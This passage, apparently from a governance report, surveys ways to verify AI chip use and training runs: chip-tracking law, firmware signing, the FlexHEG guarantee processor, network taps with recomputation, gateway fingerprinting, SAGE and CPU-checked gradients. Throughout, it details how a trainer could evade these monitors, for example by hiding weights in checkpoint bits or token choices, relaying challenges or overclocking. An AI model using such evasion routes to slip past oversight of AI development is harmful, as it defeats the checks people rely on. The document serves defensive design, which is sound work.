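Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and counts periodic on-site audits as one. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

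The chip industry has given different accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine.

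As of early December 2026 the Act was not yet law. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

On 30 November, NVIDIA had already announced on its own initiative that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). An open-source program on each server collects data about the GPUs and sends it to a service that NVIDIA runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. In its 2025 post, NVIDIA had contrasted hardware controls with optional,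 user-controlled software. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but it is no longer optional for these providers.

None of these measures would record a collective. Inspections and inventories could still help an auditor build a register of GPU keys, but it would be incomplete. Huang testified that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but denied that NVIDIA had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. If NVIDIA doesn't know where all its chips are, a trainer could own some that no one has listed.

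### Open designs and public logs

An open-source root of trust would let outsiders inspect part of the design that they now have to trust without checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, and OpenTitan as examples. A GPU maker could build such a design into its chip to hold the witness's keys and hash the other firmware before that firmware runs. Anyone could then search the published circuits and boot code for a hidden way to extract a key.

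An open block can accurately report the hash of closed firmware without showing what that firmware does, so the recorder and the counter would have to be open too. Even then, a published design doesn't prove that the foundry made the same circuit.

A public log would make it harder for a maker to prepare special firmware for one customer. The maker would add the hash of every release to a Merkle tree that only grows, and publish the tree's root. The auditor would accept a report only if its firmware hashes were in the log. The log's operator could show the auditor one list and everyone else another, so auditors in different places would have to compare roots. To show what a release does, the maker would also have to publish source code that others can compile to exactly the same file.

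Keys are harder to open to inspection because they have to stay secret. One option is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a private key from tiny variations in the chip's material. Nobody at the factory would then need to choose the key or burn it into fuses, so the factory would have no copy to destroy. The auditor would still have to check that the circuit doesn't reveal the private key when someone registers the matching public key.

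### Several signers and several makers

If a GPU accepts only firmware that k of n organisations have signed, no company or government can change the witness on its own. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a procedure in which the device hashes the new firmware, counts valid signatures from different approved signers, and installs the update once the count reaches k.

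When a firmware update needs signatures from k of n signers, raising k makes it harder to approve bad firmware but easier to block a security patch, because any n − k + 1 signers can block an update by refusing to sign. If three of five must sign, it takes three signers to approve bad firmware and three to block a patch. If four must sign, it takes four to approve bad firmware but only two to block a patch.

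Suppose each of five keys has a 5% chance of leaking during a run. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least three leak is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

compared with 5% for a single key. The benefit mostly disappears if all five signers use the same key-storage product or answer to the same government.

Several organisations could also share the job of registering chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors manufacturing publish its own table of device keys, so that anyone can compare the tables. A false entry would then have to appear in every table to go unnoticed.

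They also suggest buying the checking processor from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all three chips, and accepting the majority result. One compromised chip then couldn't falsify the result, though it might be able to sabotage the machine. For a GPU witness, the three processors would also need separate access to the traffic. If one maker's circuit supplies all three with the same false data, they will produce matching false records. Different designers may also use the same foundry, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the accelerators now in use.

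### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

Inspectors can check that a chip matches its design by stripping it layer by layer and imaging the circuits, but this destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample. Let f be the share of altered chips and d the chance that the laboratory recognises an altered chip when it examines one. By the same reasoning as for opening random servers, inspectors who want to find at least one altered chip in a large fleet with probability c must examine m chips, where

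m ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f·d).

| Share of chips altered | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance | For a 99% chance, if the laboratory misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 90 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 182 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,209 |

Destroying 459 GPUs would remove 2.8% of the chips in a cluster of 16,384, the size of Meta's. There, 0.1% is only 16 chips, and a 99% chance of including at least one of them would require destroying about 4,100 by exact calculation, slightly below the table's figure but still a quarter of the cluster.

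The auditor may not need to find such small shares. In the earlier example of a cluster capable of 10^26 operations, 1% of the chips could do 10^24 unrecorded operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Sampling for alterations to 1% or more of the chips would catch an evasion large enough to reach that threshold, provided the trainer isn't also using chips outside the cluster.

The auditor would have to choose which chips to sample after the trainer installs them, and take those chips before anyone can swap them. Otherwise, the sample is weak evidence about the chips that do the training.

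A foundry that changes the mask, the stencil it uses to print the circuits, alters every chip it makes with that mask. Then f is 100%, and examining one chip is enough if the laboratory can recognise the change. If its equipment can't detect the change, examining more chips won't help, because the laboratory will miss it every time. The laboratory also needs a trusted design to compare the chip with, which the public doesn't have for an H100.

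*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a way to count operations on the chip using security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Inspectors could compare a block that small with its published design far more easily than they could a whole H100, which has 80 billion transistors. But they would also have to make sure that the surrounding circuits can't bypass the block.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

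Petrie and Aarne combine most of these measures in one proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). The proposal is part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a three-part report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. FlexHEG's two main components are a small, open "guarantee processor", which observes what an accelerator does and signs a certificate if the work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

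For strong guarantees, the paper favours placing the guarantee processor on the only path by which data enters and leaves the enclosure, an arrangement it calls an interlock. Because the processor monitors this path, the auditor needs to trust less of what happens inside the accelerator. The processor could also read the accelerator's memory and recompute some results. The paper suggests giving it about as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU, enough to repeat roughly 0.5% of the chip's work.

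Interlocks could keep a shared count of operations. Each one would store a separate total for every accelerator that contributed to its data, and send the list along with any data that leaves. The receiver would keep the higher figure for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A single running total would count A's 2,000 operations twice and give 5,000. For a million accelerators, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

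To start quickly, Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the interlock in the network card, which a third party could replace without redesigning the GPU. The card carries only traffic that leaves the node, so the interlock would miss traffic that stays inside. The card could read tensors from GPU memory, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks such access by other makers' devices. A sophisticated trainer might also falsify what the card reads. An interlock for NVLink would have to be on the GPU, next to it or at the switch, and on an H100 it would have to handle about nine times as much data per second as a fast network card.

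The enclosure can be as small as a chip or as large as a data centre. For an audit of past work, it only has to show whether someone has opened it. For a promise about future work, it would also have to disable the accelerator before an intruder could bypass the rules. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but technicians can't repair a failed GPU without opening one, and the design has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. IBM and Private Machines sell four security devices with the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware, and nobody has publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think a national government could probably defeat the best existing enclosures.

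With FlexHEG, an auditor would depend less on the GPU maker, but would have to trust the foundry that makes the guarantee processor, the people who seal the enclosure, and the organisations that sign updates. The open design and random inspections make it possible to check whether some of that trust is justified. Much of FlexHEG has not yet been built, though Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use.

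### How long would new silicon take?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom silicon suitable for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators, including specification, formal verification of the design, manufacturing, certification and installation across clusters. They say an open design such as FlexHEG would take longer because countries would first have to agree on it. Most other published estimates are shorter.

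| Estimate | Development | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, custom silicon | Not separated | Not separated | 6–10 years |
| Aarne and colleagues, on-chip mechanisms | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, built into the accelerator | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, retrofit or firmware, if integration is easy | Not separated | Not separated | 2–4 years |

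The second row comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Petrie and Aarne base their deployment figure on how quickly new NVIDIA chips make older ones useless for leading models, and they count from when a maker begins serious work. The second and third rows share an author, Onni Aarne, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group also has a reason to favor its own estimate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for a cryptographic protocol they expect to work in about three years, which looks better next to a ten-year wait for hardware, while Petrie and Aarne are proposing the hardware.

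NVIDIA's move from unencrypted NVLink on Hopper to encrypted links on Blackwell gives a rough check on the estimate of one to four years for development. Adding one new circuit and the software to use it took about one chip generation, which fits that range. But NVIDIA wanted this feature for its own customers and didn't have to open the design or satisfy a foreign inspector. Six years seems a reasonable guess for a recorder that rival governments would accept, and ten is possible if they have to negotiate the design first.

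If a maker started at the beginning of 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034 under the estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years, or between 2033 and 2037 under the estimate of six to ten years. An auditor of a single new cluster could start sooner, when the first GPUs with a recorder arrive. But older GPUs without a recorder would remain useful for leading models for another three or four years, and a trainer could do undeclared work on them.

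## Which other ways of checking need less trust in the GPU?

A GPU with a built-in recorder is years away, and the auditor would still have to trust its maker. Several research groups have designed checks that don't require trusting the GPU. Some record traffic from outside or monitor the hardware around the processor, while others test the GPU or repeat its work. Many could run on machines that trainers already own, but most reveal little about what happens inside a node.

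### Taps, stored hashes and recomputation

Cankaya describes one such design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The design is meant for an agreement between rival states, where the trainer's government may help the trainer cheat and the auditor's government may try to steal the trainer's secrets.

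The draft rejects TEEs as a foundation for its proposed system. Cankaya argues that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial chipmakers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

1. The auditor's taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. The taps are fixed circuits that run no software and don't interpret the traffic.
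2. Both sides store the hashes. The trainer keeps the data itself, or a way to reproduce it, and lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the trainer loads the matching data into an isolated audit cluster in its own building.
4. The trainer, the auditor and a third party have each supplied computers for this cluster. Each set checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
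5. The three sets compare results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the cluster. If they don't, nothing leaves and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

Cankaya claims that no digital part of this system needs the trust of both sides. For example, the auditor owns the tap, so the trainer worries that it will send out weights along with the hashes. A fibre splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, would copy everything the tap sends so that the trainer can check it against its own hashes. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or shape of its light pulses, so the trainer's equipment would convert the signal to electricity and send it out again on its own schedule. The auditor has no reason to trust that equipment, but it could use a second splitter to compare the tap's signal with the equipment's output.

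The audit cluster can even use GPUs that nobody trusts. A small device that the auditor trusts gives the GPU the inputs of a computation but not the result that the trainer claimed, then compares the GPU's result with the claimed one. This prevents a compromised GPU from copying the claimed result. In the earlier two-GPU example, the GPU would receive the activation 3 and the weight 1, but not the claimed product.

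The claim covers only digital parts. Both sides still have to trust the people who inspect the cables and guard the building. Cankaya wants to monitor continuously who enters, which devices they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sound. A trainer could use such signals to get results past the taps. Blocking these signals completely is probably impossible, but keeping them below a kilobit per second looks achievable. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

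Nobody has built the system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to invite corrections. As a proof of concept for one component, Cankaya has written a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding in software for Qwen3 4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. Repeating a computation exactly requires matching that rounding, as well as the weights, software versions, batch size and division of work. The audit computers would therefore not need NVIDIA GPUs, though the program isn't yet optimised for speed and handles inference, not training.

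### Fingerprinting everything at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues extend the tap into a gateway for a whole data centre in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026). The gateway sits on every link to the outside world and is meant to stop a trainer from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

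A trainer can hide a message in header fields that the sender can fill with almost any number, or in the gaps between packets, so hashing the contents of each packet would not be enough. The gateway overwrites the free fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number, both reveal, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit. If the trainer reveals 1011 and the auditor 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

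The gateway then hashes the contents in groups. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the data centre sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the auditor challenges that hash, the trainer supplies both prompts, the audit cluster regenerates both answers, and the 150 rebuilt packets must give the same hash.

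The trainer would have to store a lot of data. For 100,000 GPUs generating 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes a year if every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper. But the disks would cost only about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers themselves. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a rerun that tolerates small rounding differences can't settle every choice. That leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

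0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the GPUs do nothing but generate text and the trainer controls all of it. An exact rerun would close the leak.

So far the gateway is a design and a Python simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built network switches that clean headers at that speed, but the gateway as a whole has not yet been tested in hardware.

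### What these records miss in training

In inference, results leave the servers constantly and in small pieces, and an auditor can check each piece separately. Cankaya calculates how much assurance these checks would give if zero-knowledge proofs replaced the audit cluster. One existing system takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Dedicating 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 to this work could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed in a day, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

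The auditor can also use inference records to estimate how busy the GPUs were. If the declared answers account for 21 hours of a node's computing time in a day, undeclared work can have taken at most three hours. This indirect estimate is the main thing the auditor can infer about the inside of a node under either design. It puts an upper limit on hidden work but does not show whether there was any.

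Training sends out much less data. Cankaya notes that an auditor would have to draw the boundary around as much as the whole training cluster, or tap the fast links between nodes. The wider boundary would let the auditor record the training data going in and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) coming out, but not the gradients and activations, which stay inside. Tapping the links between nodes would add the gradients, but researchers don't yet know whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds. Neither paper proposes a tap on NVLink.

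Recomputation is also harder. By the earlier estimate, one update of Llama 3.1 405B took 16,384 GPUs about six seconds, or 27 GPU-hours. Cankaya suggests that an audit cluster might be as small as three server racks, one for each party. If a rack held 72 GPUs of the same speed, it would take about 23 minutes to repeat one update. To check less than a full update, the auditor would need intermediate values that only the trainer could supply, so the check would again depend on the trainer's own commitments.

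Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, and doesn't directly prevent the work itself. A cluster used only for training produces few answers in which to hide those results, but a trainer could hide them in its checkpoints. If a trainer exports 405 billion weights and the audit allows either value in the last bit of each, those bits can hold 51 gigabytes, enough for a second model with about 50 billion weights at one byte each. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, so a trainer could send instructions for an undeclared run inside ordinary prompts.

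The results of undeclared training might not have to leave the cluster. A trainer could train an undeclared model there and use it to generate training text for the declared one. The gateway would then have no record of that text arriving, so the auditor could ask where it came from.

Cankaya also offers an optional check of a server's memory. The auditor fills all of the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen parts of it under a deadline. If the server answers correctly and in time, it has no room for anything else, including the weights of a hidden model. The deadline is meant to catch a server that fetches the data from another server, which takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds from local memory. Overwriting the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and their solid-state drives would take hours.

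Such a wipe gives no evidence about past work, but it would force a hidden run to start again unless the trainer had secretly saved its weights elsewhere, for example in a declared checkpoint. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can use timing to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Hardware beside the processor

Cankaya and colleagues mention two kinds of hardware that could sit close to a GPU without being part of its processor. One is a chiplet, a small separate chip in the same package, which Petrie proposed in 2025. It would be based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and would monitor memory traffic.

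A memory monitor would cover jobs that fit on one GPU, which the NVLink recorder misses, because even those jobs have to read their weights from memory. An H100's memory delivers about 3,350 GB/s, so hashing all of that traffic would take 34 recorders of 100 GB/s, compared with nine for NVLink. The monitor would still miss values that a fused kernel keeps in the processor's registers. Because the monitor's chiplet belongs inside the GPU's package, the GPU maker would probably have to help build it in, even if another company designed it.

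Another option is a tamper-proof enclosure around the accelerator, like the one in the FlexHEG proposal. It could keep out memory interposers and show whether someone has swapped a registered GPU, but it does not observe the computation. Cankaya considers seals a useful extra layer but doubts they will stop a highly capable state in the near future, so also wants cameras, sensors or guards.

### Testing a GPU with a stopwatch

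A GPU without security hardware can still give some evidence about the code it runs. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, built a program for NVIDIA's A100 that computes a checksum over its own instructions. A trusted program on the host's CPU, protected by Intel's SGX, sends a random challenge and times the answer. The checksum keeps every part of the GPU busy, so an altered program either returns the wrong checksum or answers late because of the extra work needed to correct it.

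The first difficulty was making the checksum code as fast as possible, because an attacker who found a faster way to compute the same checksum could use the time saved to run something else. NVIDIA doesn't document the A100's native instructions, so the researchers worked out their format and wrote the code by hand. The code used 99% of the GPU's peak capacity and took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. They set the detection threshold at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds. When they added one idle instruction to a loop of 428, even the fastest runs took 0.4966 seconds.

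Once the GPU answers correctly and on time, it agrees on a secret key with the trusted program. The GPU then accepts only commands that carry proof of this key. For programs that run longer than about 14 milliseconds, this adds less than 5% to the running time, not counting encryption.

However, that precise result came from a version without one of the planned defences, in which SAGE rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. This is meant to stop an attacker from running an altered program while computing the checksum over a clean copy stored elsewhere. The rewriting version reached only 75% of peak capacity, which leaves spare capacity that an attacker could use for extra work. The researchers got it back to 100% by adding an inner loop, but the CPU then needed between 8 and 39 minutes to check the answer, which they considered impractical. They suggest that NVIDIA, with its knowledge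 of the chip, could do better.

The method has a deeper problem against a trainer, who can choose the hardware. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the trusted program knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and that the attacker is remote and can change only software. An earlier version of the paper, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), allowed the attacker physical access but ruled out attacks on the GPU chip. The extra instruction slowed the average run by only 0.7%, so running the GPU 1% above its declared clock speed would hide the slowdown.

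The trainer could also pass the challenge to a faster GPU. Ivanov and colleagues reply that sending it over a network adds a delay, which the test can be tuned to detect. That may work for a GPU in another city, but inside one building the round trip takes 1 to 2 microseconds, about a thousand times less than the 2.3-millisecond margin in their test.

An auditor might find SAGE most useful for starting a hashing program on older GPUs that lack a confidential mode. The tests used one GPU at a time, so nobody knows how the method would work with eight GPUs that exchange data over NVLink.

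### A CPU that repeats some of the GPU's work

The system in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* relies on the GPU only for correct answers. It certifies training with differential privacy, in which the trainer limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a trainer has a reason to cheat. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor keeps the official copy of the model and generates the noise, while the GPU computes the gradients.

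In each step, the GPU commits to its gradient before the virtual machine decides whether to recompute it. If the virtual machine checks 10% of the steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 false gradients. The CPU runs these checks in the background while training continues, and the trainer gets its certificate only when all of them have passed.

A CPU and a GPU round differently, so their gradients never match exactly, and a dishonest trainer could push every step slightly in its favour while staying within the tolerance. The system therefore adds up the small differences it finds and stops the run when the total exceeds a limit. It recomputes suspicious cases at higher precision. For the language models tested, a run has at most a 5% chance of passing with more accumulated deviation than about 5 to 10 completely false gradients would cause. This approach avoids the overhead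 of making the GPU's arithmetic repeatable.

The researchers tested the system on one GPU and a virtual machine with 64 CPUs. They fine-tuned language models with up to about 355 million weights, using a method that updates only a few added weights. Checking 10% of the steps slowed training by 4.4% to 14.9%, and checking 15% slowed it by 11.7% to 30.2%. Training entirely on the protected CPU would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU.

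The design deliberately tolerates a few false gradients, because 50 of them gave the attacker little benefit in most tests. That threshold doesn't hold in every setting, and in an image-recognition test with light noise, 120 false gradients raised accuracy from 72% to 85%. Random checks of 5% of the steps would very probably have caught that attack. In general, though, an auditor has to know how much an attacker could gain from rare fraud.

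The measured ratio of CPU to GPU speed suggests that an eight-GPU node would need about 410 to 470 CPUs of the kind tested to keep up with checks of 10% of the steps, and more if its GPUs were designed for large-scale training. A long run can use a lower checking rate. If 1% of a million updates were false, checking one update in a thousand would miss all of them less than once in 10,000 runs. That rate would require only four or five such CPUs per node.

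The method is attractive for checking arithmetic inside a node because the CPU recomputes the gradient from the training data, so it doesn't matter how the GPUs divided the work or what they sent over NVLink. But a correct gradient shows only that the declared work happened. The check would still pass if the same GPUs did undeclared work between steps. The certificate also depends on AMD's SEV-SNP, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

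### How the methods compare

| Method | What it observes inside the node | Whom the auditor must trust | New hardware | Overhead | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU witness | Tensors in collectives | GPU maker, and the CPU maker if the witness runs in guest software | New GPU circuits, or none for a software witness | 11–24% for confidential mode in tests, plus hashing | Proposed |
| Taps and recomputation | Nothing directly | Makers of its own devices; inspectors and guards | Taps and an audit cluster, from existing parts | Goal of under 10% of the hardware's cost | Working draft |
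| Fingerprinting gateway | Nothing directly | As for taps | A gateway, from existing parts | Storage under 1% of the data centre's cost; delay not measured | Design and simulation |
| HBM chiplet | Memory traffic | Makers of the chiplet and the package | A new chip in the GPU's package | Unknown | Proposed |
| Tamper-proof enclosure | Signs of tampering, but no computation | Maker of the enclosure; whoever seals and inspects it | An enclosure | None on the computation; repairs are harder | Proposed for accelerators |
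| SAGE | Whether one GPU started the chosen program | Intel; NVIDIA; whoever vouches for the GPU's model and clock | None | Half a second per test, then under 5% for longer programs | Prototype on single A100s |
| CPU that repeats samples | Whether sampled gradients are correct | AMD | None | 4.4–14.9% | Prototype on one GPU with small models |

Only the GPU witness and the chiplet would record data as it moves inside the node. The two working prototypes check something narrower, and each requires trust in a CPU maker instead.

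### Combining methods, and what they share

The main argument for combining methods, and the basis of Cankaya's draft, is that a trainer who wants to cheat secretly has to evade all of them every time. A single detection defeats such a trainer, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind discovery can try again after a failure. Ivanov and colleagues argue similarly that a GPU that passes both SAGE and NVIDIA's attestation is trustworthy as long as either method is sound.

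That argument requires the methods to fail independently. Suppose that each of three checks has a 20% chance of missing a certain fraud. If the misses are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now add a 5% chance of a single event that disables all three, such as a bribed guard. The probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%,

and a fourth check that relies on the same guard would hardly lower it.

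Several of the combinations above share a weakness. SAGE needs Intel's SGX, and NVIDIA's attestation needs a confidential virtual machine. On an Intel server, a trainer who can defeat the CPU's protection may be able to defeat both checks. The taps, the audit cluster and the enclosures all depend on inspectors who work in the trainer's building.

Cankaya notes that the three sets of computers in the audit cluster protect each other only if they don't share flaws, and therefore calls for different suppliers and as little common code as possible. Hiding the claimed result from an untrusted GPU doesn't fully solve this problem. If a maker built the same hidden rule into the trainer's GPUs and the audit GPUs, both would produce the same wrong answer without access to each other's results. Repeating some samples in software on another maker's processor would expose this.

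Methods can also cover different things, and then one can't make up for another's failure. Recomputation can catch false arithmetic that a GPU witness would accurately record, but it would miss undeclared collectives, which the witness can catch. If the witness fails, recomputation still checks the declared work, but the auditor has only memory wipes and estimates of spare computing time to limit what else the node could have done.
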